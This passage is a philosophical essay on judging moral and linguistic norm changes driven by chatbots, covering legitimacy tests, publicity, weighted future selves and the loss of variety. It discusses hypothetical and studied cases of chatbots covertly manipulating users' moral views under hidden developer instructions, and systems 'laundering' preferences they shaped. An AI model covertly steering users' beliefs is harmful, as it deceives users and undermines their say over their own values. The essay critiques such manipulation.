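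This shows that the earlier people could, in principle, have been persuaded. It won't satisfy a relativist, who thinks that moral judgements are true only relative to the standards of some group. The relativist will say that every society has many standards, and that historians notice the ones that won. The same firm may also have prized family loyalty, and if nepotism had spread, defenders of nepotism could have described that as a deeper understanding of loyalty. A moral realist, who thinks that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, worries instead that a society with cruel standards could apply them more and more consistently without making progress.

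Another reply is that some old norms depended on factual mistakes. Sauer quotes Kim Sterelny's account of Inuit hunters who changed their routes to avoid giant fish and birds that did not exist. He also notes that most people believe crime is getting worse when it is falling, and that this belief increases the demand for harsh sentences. When a norm changes because people have corrected a factual mistake, anyone judging the change needs only a standard of factual accuracy, which the earlier society also had. Milder talk about ex-prisoners passes this test if people adopted it because they learned that fewer reoffend than they had thought, but not if they merely picked up a phrase.

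Prinz, a relativist, can accept much of this. He allows that one set of values may be more consistent than another, or fit the facts better, but he regards these as non-moral advantages. Two people can agree on every fact about the manager and still disagree about whether he should have helped his cousin. Removing bias is more contentious than removing error, since some people see favouring relatives as a duty rather than a bias. A realist will welcome better information but will still want to know whether the new norm is right.

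The third reply is to look for gains that supporters of rival moral theories would all recognise. Sauer's example is well-being. Utilitarians want to maximise it, Kantians accept a duty to promote other people's happiness, and virtue theorists see good conduct as the way to a flourishing life, so they can all welcome a change that leaves fewer people hungry. This is probably the most useful of the three replies in practice, because the judge doesn't need to have chosen the right theory.

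A relativist can object that these theories come from a few related traditions. But Sauer thinks there is strong evidence that people in very different cultures share basic moral values. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell build their account of progress on examples that nearly everyone accepts. Bina objects that wide approval doesn't make a change good, and that people who treated it as proof would have defended many bad customs.

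Moral realists treat agreement as at most evidence that a norm is true. Huemer argues that societies have converged on liberal values over time because they have been getting closer to the moral truth. Kitcher instead explains moral truth in terms of progress, and thinks we call a moral rule true when it has lasted and is unlikely to be improved on. Even if Huemer's argument works in general, it would be weak for an AI-driven shift. If millions of people agree after consulting the same few chatbots, the chatbots explain the agreement without any appeal to moral truth.

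None of these replies lets the judge step outside all moral standards, but they make it harder to dismiss some verdicts as self-flattery. Milder talk about the unmarried couple does well on all three, and much better than milder talk about the manager. Many older societies already valued leaving harmless people alone, some of the old disapproval of unmarried couples rested on false beliefs, and few moral theories condemn the couple.

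### Annoyance and familiarity

People often judge a new norm by how it feels. In 1975, the *New York Times* reported that employers had told women who complained of sexual harassment that they were prudish and couldn't take a joke. *Why Moral Progress is Annoying* (Westra and Kelly, 2024) uses this example to criticise what it calls the "eyeroll heuristic", the assumption that a moral demand is safe to ignore if it is preachy and annoying.

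Westra and Kelly trace annoyance at new norms to the mental processes people use to learn and follow local ones. At home, people follow norms so easily that they hardly notice doing it. For a traveller abroad, ordering a meal or catching a train takes effort, and being slightly out of step all day wears her out. Westra and Kelly call this feeling "affective friction". People can also feel it at home when norms change, and being corrected by someone younger makes it worse. Some then break the new norm on purpose to show which side they are on.

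Annoyance is weak evidence that a new norm is bad if good new norms annoy people almost as often. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 80% of bad new norms annoy people at first and 70% of good ones do. If someone starts out thinking a norm is equally likely to be good or bad, finding it annoying should raise their estimate of the chance that it is bad from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%.

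Westra and Kelly agree that friction sometimes keeps out harmful norms, but they argue that its function is to keep people in step with those around them, whatever the merits of the local rules. This counts against seeing friction as a filter that stops bad norms and wrongly rejects only a few good ones. Resistance may still be useful if it gives people time to judge a new norm. Sauer, who is generally optimistic about new norms, recommends trying them on a small scale and spreading the ones that work. A popular chatbot, by contrast, can change how it talks to hundreds of millions of people overnight.

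It also matters what people are uncomfortable about. Westra and Kelly discuss Céline Leboeuf's work on the anger of people who live with racism. That anger responds to a lasting injustice, while friction responds to unfamiliarity, although the two can feel alike. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the complaint would still make sense after ten years of getting used to the norm. The complaint that a phrase sounds fake might not, but an applicant who lost a promotion to the manager's cousin would have just as good a complaint as before.

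The same reasoning counts against treating comfort with a new norm as evidence that it is better. The psychological mechanisms that Westra and Kelly describe adapt to unjust norms as readily as to just ones, so we would expect milder language to feel natural in ten years whether or not it was an improvement. John Stuart Mill warned that once people stop debating an opinion, they forget the reasons for it and often much of what it means. Albersmeier discusses this as a possible drawback of moral progress, since people may adopt a better view and then no longer understand why it is better.

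### Can a way of speaking be better or worse?

Most linguists would not call the spread of "delve" progress or decay. People have complained about the decline of English for centuries, usually about things that turned out to be harmless. In 1712 Jonathan Swift proposed a body of experts to fix the language. One of the words he disliked was "mob", shortened from a Latin phrase, but hardly anyone minds it now.

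The linguists' main argument is that speakers make up for the distinctions their language loses. Old English used word endings to show who did what to whom. As most of those endings disappeared, speakers came to rely more on word order and prepositions to show the same thing. Standard English no longer distinguishes "thou" from "you", so many dialects have created new plurals such as "y'all" and "youse". Complaints that a usage is illogical are also weak, and they are often objections to the people who talk that way. Standard Spanish uses the same kind of double negative that critics call illogical in "I didn't see nobody", and nobody thinks Spanish speakers are confused.

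This is a strong case against treating a change as bad just because it is a change, but it doesn't show that every change is harmless. Repairs take time, and meanwhile a useful distinction may be missing. If "I have some concerns" comes to cover both a misplaced comma and a crack in a bridge, an engineer who writes it about the crack may not get the attention she needs. She will probably find a stronger phrase eventually, but the bridge could fail first. Readers can also lose information when software makes every letter equally polished, because a polished letter no longer shows that the writer took any trouble over it.

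Language can also change for the better. Sauer, drawing on Miranda Fricker, describes a time when a boss could pat his secretary on the bottom and everyone involved might regard it as normal. It took decades for people to develop the ideas they needed to say what was wrong with it. Westra and Kelly make a similar case for using the pronouns that people ask for. The new habit takes some effort, but they think it is a fairly easy way to show respect. Both changes are moral improvements because the new words help people name a wrong or show respect.

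The stigma attached to some dialects is another exception. A dialect can be just as expressive as the standard language, yet its speakers can still lose out on jobs because of it. (Whether the loss of a dialect would matter in itself is a separate question about the value of variety.) Chatbots could reduce this disadvantage in hiring, since a dialect speaker can now produce an application letter in the standard language in seconds. They could also increase it for anyone who writes without help. A recruiter who used to overlook a dialect form because many applicants used it may take it for carelessness when every other letter is in the standard language.

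## Judging how the change came about

Suppose Mei asks a chatbot to help her word a complaint about a manager who has promoted his cousin. The developer has secretly instructed the chatbot to make users more lenient about nepotism. After ten minutes Mei decides the promotion wasn't so bad and drops the complaint. Even someone who thinks the old norm was too harsh may feel the developer has treated Mei badly.

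Some writers therefore judge how a new norm came about as well as the norm itself. They think people are entitled to a say in what they believe about right and wrong. A more practical reason is that a hidden method works as well for bad norms as for good ones. People can also often judge how a norm came about when they disagree about the result. Strict Mei would call her new view worse and lenient Mei would call it better, but both could agree on whether somebody tricked her into it.

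### Ammann's account of legitimate change

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that human values are malleable, that some changes are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how values change. She judges legitimacy only by the process of change. All three people in her examples end up loving jazz, so the result can't explain why we judge the cases differently.

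Daniel dozes through a jazz concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively to jazz for several weeks and eventually loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love jazz. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system shows Finley video after video about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

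Ammann's test is how far the person determined the change, including whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have freely chosen to attend the first meetings, but the cult then undermined her ability to choose. Finley's case falls between these two. Finley could have stopped watching the videos but never set out to love jazz, and video recommendation systems can encourage compulsive viewing. Mei's case looks worse than Finley's. She could have closed the chat, but she didn't know there was a change to stop, and somebody had decided in advance how she should change.

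Self-determination doesn't settle every case. Someone who takes an antidepressant may come to care about different things, and few people would object if they took it voluntarily. But if the drug has a rare effect on values that nobody mentioned, they didn't choose that change. We could require people to approve the change in advance, but they may later disagree with their earlier selves. For example, a pacifist might accept a million dollars to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to kill. He foresees that he will then be more willing to take a second pill, so he signs a contract forbidding it. After the first pill, he wants to cancel the contract.

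A chatbot could produce the same conflict. A man ashamed of his contempt for immigrants might tell it to argue with him daily for six months and ignore any request to stop, then ask it to stop in the second month. Stopping would respect what he wants now, while continuing would respect what he wanted when he set the rule. The principle "let him determine it himself" supports both. Ammann presents her account as a starting point and accepts the drawback that it would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow back out. She thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk something much worse.

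### Would people accept the influence if they knew?

A more specific test, publicity, is whether people would accept the influence if someone told them about it. If told about the instruction, Mei would probably want to know who wrote it and why, and might well stop listening. A campaigner who announces that she wants to change your mind about nepotism passes easily. Influence can also pass if it is hidden when it happens, as when a smoker asks his friends to discourage him without telling him each time.

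*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation in a similar way. A persuader openly argues for a position that the listener can evaluate, while manipulation covertly serves an aim that the user hasn't agreed to and has no reason to suspect. The paper treats whether a manipulation was right or wrong as a separate question, since covert influence sometimes benefits the user.

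In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 participants seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful aim. Some participants used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics during the conversation and explained what hidden aim each might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of participants who saw no labels.

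This suggests most of the influence depended on people not knowing about it. But a label reading "manipulation" could also put people off good advice, and the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from that, because every participant's chatbot had a harmful aim. Finding out would require testing the same labels on a chatbot that argues fairly for something worthwhile.

Disclosure doesn't always weaken an influence. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after an explicit warning about the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote. The participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) clearly noticed that an AI was tailoring its advice to their circumstances, and their rankings still moved towards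 its recommendations. An influence doesn't pass the publicity test just by surviving disclosure. It may survive because the arguments are good, or because people can't correct for a bias they know about, so we still have to ask whether they accept the influence.

Nor can we infer acceptance from how much people like the chatbot. In the Hong Kong experiment, participants found the persuading chatbot and the neutral one about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the influence. This is fairly indirect evidence, since people can notice that a chatbot is arguing for leniency and still like it. But it does show that a covert persuader can seem as pleasant as a neutral chatbot.

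### Reasons and refusal

We can also ask whether the change came through reasons that the person could assess. Mei can check the chatbot's claim that the cousin has run a similar department, but if it tells her that compassionate people like her don't judge others, she has nothing to check. The difficult case is a chatbot that offers only true and relevant arguments but has instructions to leave out everything on the other side. Mei can assess each argument she hears, but she can't assess the selection unless she knows that someone has made one.

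The reasons behind a moral change can involve emotion, as long as the emotion fits the facts. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* cites research in which reasoned persuasion without emotional resonance often failed to change moral positions, because moral judgement depends heavily on intuition and feeling. A test that disqualified emotion would therefore rule out much ordinary moral learning. A true account of an applicant who lost the promotion may make Mei angry, and that anger responds to a real loss. An invented story about the cousin's sick child would stir her sympathy just as well, but she would be responding to something that had not happened.

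The remaining test is whether people could have refused. The Hong Kong participants could reject anything the chatbot said, but they couldn't decline the attempt to change their morals, because they didn't know about it. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which is about robots that adapt to their users, says influence can be acceptable if users know about it, can turn it down and are being helped towards something they want. Mei's chatbot fails the first two conditions, and probably the third, since she came for help with a complaint.

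Refusal also has to be a realistic option. If Mei's employer requires all complaints to go through the chatbot, she has little choice about using it, even if a notice at the top of the screen tells her about its leanings.

### Why later approval is weak evidence

Letting people judge for themselves afterwards may seem natural. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed something like this for "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option, such as putting the healthy dishes first on a menu. Sunstein (2024) explains that the aim is to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

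Influence that changes people's values also changes the standards by which they judge it. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience illustrates this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines these as experiences, such as falling in love for the first time, that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change their core preferences and goals. Someone deciding whether to have such an experience can't fully know what it will be like, and afterwards will judge it by the values it gave them. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, concede that the criterion in their title then gives no unique answer, because people might be happy with their choice either way.

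The Hong Kong chatbot made some judgements more lenient and others stricter. If the people affected came to approve of their new views, that approval would count in favour of whichever direction the developer had picked.

Approval can also reflect a lack of alternatives. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that adjusts unintentionally to what is available. He distinguishes it from deliberately learning to want less. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water and apparently felt no anger about it. After a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation, they became much more discontented, so the programme made things worse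 if judged by satisfaction alone.

Office workers might likewise stop minding nepotism because they have given up hope of stopping it. Critics of the idea worry, reasonably, that outsiders will dismiss any contentment they dislike as adaptive. One safeguard is to check whether the contentment lasts when people have a real alternative, such as a working complaints procedure.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Most users who adopted false beliefs that the AI had validated, such as conspiracy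 theories, went on believing them, but some who sent messages drafted by the AI regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". People may find it easier to disown a message than a belief, since a belief affects how they judge other things.

The thumbs ratings come from a self-selected group, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. They are still a reason not to treat users' approval as proof that a change came about fairly, particularly if companies train their systems on that approval. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for what could follow, where a system gradually shapes what users want towards its own objectives and then appears to be serving their wishes.

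Asking people for approval beforehand avoids this problem but is too conservative. The man who despises immigrants might reject in advance the conversation that would end his contempt, and many people would refuse any challenge to a view they grew up with.

### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, finds that requiring approval both before and after the change can fail too. He imagines two people deciding whether to adopt a child. The numbers stand for how much each person values a whole life with or without a child.

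| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards adoption would pass. But adoption takes this person from a life they value at 120 or more to one they value at 12. If they had stayed child-free, they would have kept their original values and felt only slight regret.

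Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves. Whoever is choosing now chooses for all of them, and should use a weighted average of their values:

value of an outcome = (weight of present self × its value to them) + (weight of future self × its value to them)

Past selves' values can also be given weight, for example if those selves made sacrifices that benefit the present self. Suppose the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the past self one quarter. For the happy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, while remaining child-free scores 12, because their values then stay the same. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, while remaining child-free scores 120. A nudge is legitimate if these weighted values favour it both before and after, so it may be legitimate to nudge the happy parent to adopt but not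 the unhappy one.

This test improves on approval before and after, but it handles manipulation badly, because the more thoroughly an influence converts someone, the more easily it passes. Suppose strict Mei values a working life under the strict norm at 10 and one under the lenient norm at 6. If the chatbot would raise her valuation of the lenient life to 16, that life scores ¾ × 6 + ¼ × 16 = 8.5, which is below 10, so the influence fails. If it would raise her valuation to 40, the score is 14.5, and the influence passes. In the happy parent's case, the future self's valuation needs only a little over 3% of the weight to outweigh the present self's.

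Pettigrew's view includes some protection against this. People may give no weight to a future self whose values they find morally abhorrent. If they haven't decided how to weight their selves, the nudger needs strong evidence of how they would decide. He also thinks it matters who does the influencing. Family and friends help shape everyone's goals, but a government that shapes its citizens' goals abuses its power, as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. He suggests that the same may be true of any actor with great power over someone's life. The developer of a chatbot that millions of people consult daily seems a plausible example.

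His test also concerns what is good for the person choosing. The norm against nepotism mainly protects other people, so even if the test showed that the chatbot hadn't mistreated Mei, the applicants might still have lost something.

### Four combinations of route and result

A fair or manipulative route can lead to a better or worse norm, as in these invented cases.

| | Fair route | Manipulative route |
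|---|---|---|
| Better norm | Parents stop hitting their children after a chatbot shows them real research and answers their objections | Parents stop after a chatbot invents studies and plays on their guilt |
| Worse norm | Staff come to accept nepotism after a chatbot argues openly for family loyalty | Staff come to accept nepotism after a chatbot with hidden instructions works on them one by one |

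Nearly everyone would welcome the parents' change of mind after real research and condemn the covert campaign for nepotism, but the other two cases are harder to judge.

**A better norm through manipulation.** Suppose the invented studies work and far fewer parents hit their children. The children are better off, and they were entitled not to be hit. But the parents still had a claim to be told the truth, even though they had no right to hit their children. A defender of the developer could say that the benefit to the children outweighs the deception, especially as the parents had no right to go on hitting. This defence assumes that honest persuasion would have worked much less well, which the developer would have to show.

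The norm may not be secure either. A parent who stopped hitting their children because of an invented study has no answer when a journalist exposes it, and may conclude that the whole case against hitting was a fraud. A developer that gets away with this deception can use it again on the next question, where its opinion may be wrong, and nobody else could object because the method is hidden.

None of this is a reason to bring back hitting. The manipulation justifies blaming the developer and correcting the falsehoods, but the norm should be judged on its merits. Some parents may start hitting again when they learn the truth, and the correction would then harm their children. Smith and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how likely this is, because its labels appeared during the conversation and not months later. It is probably best to publish the correction together with the genuine evidence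 against hitting, so that parents have true reasons to replace the false ones.

**Fair argument can produce a worse norm.** Suppose a chatbot tells the staff of many firms that it will argue for hiring relatives. It says, truthfully, that some relatives stay longer and that small firms depend on trust. It answers objections, and anyone can end the conversation. It persuades most people, and over the next few years able outsiders lose jobs to less able relatives.

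The people who changed their minds have no complaint about how the chatbot treated them, but the outsiders do, because they lost out under a norm that others adopted in conversations they took no part in. The way a norm changes can therefore be unfair to outsiders even when it is fair to the people who changed their minds.

Whether honest reasoning can lead people to a worse norm depends on what makes a norm better. If the standard is what people would conclude after good deliberation, then the thousands of people who found the argument convincing are weak evidence that the norm isn't worse. The evidence is weak because good deliberation would have included the outsiders, but a critic should still recheck her own view. If the standard is well-being or entitlement, people can reason honestly and still be wrong about which norm is better.

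The appropriate response is to argue back and perhaps to protect applicants through hiring rules. A developer who quietly retrained the chatbot to steer everyone back to the strict norm would be manipulating people to get a better norm, which has all the same problems as the invented studies.

### The objection from history

A strict test of how a change came about might condemn much of the moral change that people now admire. Kwame Anthony Appiah, in *The Honor Code* (2010), argues that the Chinese knew the case against foot-binding long before the practice collapsed. He thinks a growing sense that it disgraced China in the eyes of the world made the difference. Reformers also founded societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Appiah similarly argues that duelling declined in Britain as it came to look ridiculous.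 Economic pressure can also improve conduct, as when online price comparisons made car salespeople more honest. If all these causes of change were illegitimate, it is hard to see why a chatbot's influence deserves special criticism.

One reply relies on the narrow sense of moral progress. In *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress*, Tiribelli (2024) counts a change as progress in this sense only if it depends on many people exercising moral capacities such as reasoning. Someone who holds this view can celebrate the end of foot-binding but not call it moral progress to the extent that embarrassment caused it. This avoids the absurd implication that girls were no better off, but it doesn't show that embarrassment was a fair way to change people's minds.

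A better reply is that the historical pressures were mostly open. Families knew that reformers wanted to shame them and could say that the reformers were wrong. Shame is a poor way of giving people reasons, and it makes refusal hard, but it can pass the publicity test, which Mei's chatbot fails. Some of the pressure also helped people act on reasons they already had. A mother might have hated binding her daughter's feet and done it only because she feared that nobody would marry the girl. A pledge by other families to accept brides with unbound feet removed that fear without deceiving her.

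The influences were also more scattered. Fashion and gossip come from many people who want different things, whereas a developer can push millions of users in one direction with a single instruction. Pettigrew makes this point about power, and it explains why we might accept influence from neighbours that we wouldn't accept from a government or a large company.

These replies don't work for every case. Some good norms probably did spread through lies or threats, and an honest judge should say that they spread in a bad way. That seems acceptable as long as the criticism applies to how the norm spread and doesn't cancel the norm's benefits.

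### From individuals to populations

All these tests apply to one person at a time, but a society might lose its ability to judge norms even if no individual conversation was unfair. Tiribelli, following Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, argues that moral progress in the narrow sense requires many people to practise open-ended moral reasoning, in which they examine the rules they live by and sometimes drop them. They can do this only in favourable conditions, including free expression, dispersed control over communication technology, contact with other ways of living and a habit of giving reasons instead of appealing to authority.

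She worries that recommendation and ranking algorithms group similar people together and show them what they already agree with. People then have their views challenged less often and have less need to give reasons, so over time they may become worse at moral reasoning, which she calls deskilling. The argument is conceptual. It relies on earlier work on echo chambers and doesn't measure anyone's reasoning. It may also fit chatbots imperfectly, because a chatbot can easily supply the best case against its user's opinion, though a user who always asks it for the answer could still lose practice.

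Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build the route into the design of AI systems. Engineers usually describe alignment as making a system do what people want. Kanwal and Tran reply that people form their wants partly by interacting with the system, so alignment must also govern how those wants develop. They propose five constraints:

- **Inner coherence:** the system shouldn't set people's immediate wants against their goals and deeper values.
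- **Reflective endorsement:** people should approve, at the end, of how things went.
- **Bounded influence:** the system shouldn't shift preferences too far or too fast.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it shouldn't make people's factual errors worse.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unclear what someone wants, the system should keep their options open.

For bounded influence they compare the person's expected preferences under the AI with those under a baseline, which might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor:

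gap at time t = distance between expected preferences with the AI and expected preferences under the baseline

The gap must stay below one limit at every step, and its sum over time must stay below another.

The endorsement constraint has the weakness already described, because it counts only the judgment people make after the system has influenced them. The limit on influence could compensate, but it measures the size of a change and not its fairness. It might allow a covert chatbot to move everyone's view of nepotism by half a point, yet prevent an honest one from persuading a violent father to stop hitting his children. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge part of this problem when they say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence.

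None of the five constraints explicitly requires a system to tell users what it is trying to make them think. Adding that requirement would rule out the covert chatbot, however small its effect, but still allow the honest one to argue with the father.

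## Whether convergence on a better norm can be a harm

Suppose five regions of a country have different customs for the weeks after a death. In one, neighbours bring food. In another, they sit with the family every evening, and in a third they stay away until the funeral is over. Then people everywhere start asking chatbots what to do, and the chatbots advise them, openly and with good reasons, to ask the family what would help. Twenty years later everyone does that, and mourners in all five regions cope better than before. The new norm is better and people came to it fairly, but the regions no longer have different customs.

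Convergence is a fall in variety, and it would be a harm if it set back somebody's interests. It might instead be a lost benefit, where people miss out on something good without ending up worse off, or only a risk that something will go wrong later. Different arguments against convergence show different ones of these, and some fail if the new norm is certainly better.

### Evidence from writing style

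The best evidence of convergence so far concerns how people write. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets in three studies. It scored each text's complexity on five measures, including word repetition and the distance between grammatically linked words. The variance of these scores shows how much the texts differ from one another.

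Part of the first study tracked Reddit stories, local news articles and abstracts of computer science papers from 2018 onwards. Variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. The abstracts had already been growing more alike, but their variance then fell almost three times as fast. A rise in AI-written text also predicted later changes in variance among the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not among the news articles. The Reddit result is shaky because the test looked back 20 months in a series of only 83. Even a solid prediction can't rule out another cause that affected both the amount of AI-written text and the variance.

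The other part of the study isolates the effect of editing. The team took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, and had three language models rewrite them with neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". Both versions of a text have the same author, subject and date, so changes in fashion or topic can't explain differences between them. Sourati and colleagues report that rewriting reduced variance by 21 to 50%. In their detailed results for two of the instructions, nine of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text fall in that range, two show smaller reductions, and in one, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, variance rose by 23%. The rewriting mostly preserved meaning, with 87% of the rewritten texts scoring above 0.95 for similarity to the original on a scale where identical texts score 1.

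The experiment therefore shows what editing by a model does to a set of texts, and the trend shows what happened to the texts people posted. Neither shows that people write more alike when they write without help. The experiment also used older models, including GPT-3.5, and real users can reject suggestions they don't like.

In the second study, the team trained programs to predict an author's age group, gender, political party, personality, empathy or moral values from a text. The programs scored about six percentage points lower on texts rewritten by a model than on the originals, though still better than chance. Their errors were also systematic. For example, they often labeled rewritten speeches by Republican members of Congress as Democratic. Some of the drop may have occurred because the team trained the programs only on unedited writing. Programs trained on rewritten texts might detect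 clues that these missed.

The third study looked at known links between word choice and traits. Some largely disappeared after rewriting, such as the link between an author's gender and the use of negative emotion words. The link between those words and neuroticism survived. Several of the lost links were already very weak. The correlation between valuing loyalty and using words about friends, for example, fell from 0.075 to 0.060 and was no longer statistically significant.

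None of this measures moral norms. After rewriting, the programs more often judged that authors had strong moral concerns, but the authors had already filled in their moral questionnaires, so the rewriting couldn't have changed their answers. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) discusses a separate worry, "value homogenization", in which models amplify some values and suppress others. It examines the values that models favour when responding to everyday dilemmas, so it doesn't show whether the public's values are converging either.

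### Average quality and variety

Sourati and colleagues found that the average complexity of writing rose while its variance fell. Complexity isn't the same as quality, but quality and variety can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the five regions have equal populations and we could score how well mourners cope in each, from 0 to 10. Variety is again the probability that two people picked at random follow different customs.

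| | Scores in the five regions | Average | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Everyone asks the family | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Everyone adopts the worst custom | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Each region improves its own custom | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 8 | 0.8 |

A researcher has to measure both the average and the variety, because neither can be worked out from the other. Variety is zero whether everyone adopts the new norm or the worst old one, and an average of 8 is possible with or without variety. Researchers who find only that mourners cope better would miss the convergence, and those who find only that writing has become more uniform can't tell whether it has become better or worse.

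The last row also matters for the choice of baseline. The shared norm is a gain of three points over the past, but compared with five improved customs, it brings no gain in the average and loses all the variety. Whether that loss matters depends on what variety is good for.

### Mill on dissent and experiments in living

John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a society needs people who disagree with its accepted opinions, partly because an accepted opinion may be false, or true but incomplete. Mill thought most educated people of the eighteenth century were closer to the truth than Rousseau, who attacked the civilisation they admired. But Rousseau saw things they had missed, such as the value of a simple life and the damage done by artificial manners.

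If the new norm is certainly better than the old ones, the first reason no longer applies, but the second still does, because a norm can be better than all its rivals and still lack something that one of them had. Asking the family may be the best single rule, but people in the region where neighbours simply turned up may have understood that some mourners can't bring themselves to ask for anything. If everyone forgets this, some mourners will go without help they could have had. This harms them unless they are still better off than before, in which case they have only missed a benefit.

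Mill also warned that once people stop debating a true opinion, it becomes a "dead dogma" and its meaning is half forgotten. Similarly, a generation that has known only one custom might say "Let me know if there's anything I can do" and go home without waiting for an answer.

This argument holds even for a norm that is certainly better, but Mill didn't think it outweighed the value of agreement. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and thought that human well-being "may almost be measured by" that number. He called the loss of debate "no trifling drawback" and wanted teachers to find a substitute, as Socrates had done by questioning people until they saw that they didn't understand their own opinions. So convergence here removes a benefit that people could partly replace. A chatbot can argue against any custom for a user who asks, but Mill would have been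 only half satisfied, because he thought people needed to hear objections from someone who really believed them. If the norm does decay into an empty phrase and mourners end up alone, they are harmed, but by then people are no longer following the better norm.

Mill's case for "experiments of living" is about conduct. He wanted people to try different ways of life so that everyone could see how well they worked. He added that a custom may suit most people but not an unusual person, and that someone who follows a custom merely because it is the custom gets no practice in choosing.

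The point about unusual people applies only if the norm is better on average but not for everyone. The point about choosing applies however good the norm is, but it isn't really an argument for variety, because customs can vary widely across a country without people having chosen them. When each of the five regions had its own unquestioned custom, people may have followed it without thinking. Those who listened to the chatbots' reasons and agreed may have done more choosing than their grandparents did.

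### Variety as insurance

Variety in norms offers some protection if the new norm might be mistaken. Suppose the new norm is to ask grieving people whether they want company before visiting. They may tend to say they are fine, so nobody visits and some become seriously depressed. If one region has kept the older custom of visiting without asking, people can compare the two and notice the problem.

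Suppose that asking the family scores 8 if it works and 2 if it has this hidden fault, and that there is a 10% chance of the fault. If everyone adopts it, the expected score is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. If one region in five keeps an old custom that scores 5, the expected average is 0.8 × 7.4 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.92, which is 0.48 points lower. Suppose that after a year people compare results and everyone takes up the better custom. From then on, there is a 10% chance that everyone scores 5 instead of 2, an expected gain of 0.3 points a year. This gain makes up for the first year's loss in less than two years after the comparison.

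With a 1% chance of a fault, it takes about 20 years. If there is no chance of a fault, the region that holds out loses three points and nobody learns anything. The insurance argument therefore shows a risk, and it fails if the norm is certain to be better. In practice people are rarely certain, and they should be especially careful when a few popular models supply both the norm and the reasons for thinking it good.

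The calculation holds only if people would notice the fault and act on it, which they may not do if the norm has become locked in. It also obscures the fact that the people in the fifth region bear the harm, living with a worse custom for a year so that everyone else can learn from them. That seems acceptable if they prefer their custom or have agreed to keep it for a while, but nobody could reasonably ask children to go on being hit so that researchers have a comparison group. A less burdensome policy might be to keep good records of the old customs and let people who like them continue to follow them.

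Variety can also shrink because people copy fewer independent sources, without anyone judging the surviving norm to be better. The case for keeping other norms as insurance is then much stronger, since there was never a good reason to expect that norm to be the best.

### Cohen on keeping what already exists

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that we can have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something better. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes his example of someone who destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen objects that this person treats the first statue as having had the "merely instrumental value of being a vessel of aesthetic value". He thought we should care about the statue itself as well as the amount of beauty in the world.

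According to Bader, in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the collection of Cohen's papers with that title, Cohen also gave two other grounds for keeping things: people's personal connections to them, and the idea that we should accept some things as we find them instead of always trying to reshape them. None of these is absolute. Bader expresses the condition for replacing an old thing with a new one as

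value of the new thing − value of the old thing > extra weight for the old thing

Suppose we give each mourning custom an extra weight of 1.5. The region that scores 7 should then keep its custom, because asking the family would add only one point. The other four should change, because they would gain at least two. These weights are invented, and it's hard to say how much comfort mourners should give up for the sake of a custom. But the example shows that Cohen's view, unlike the insurance argument, gives a reason against convergence even when the new norm is certainly better, as long as it isn't better by much.

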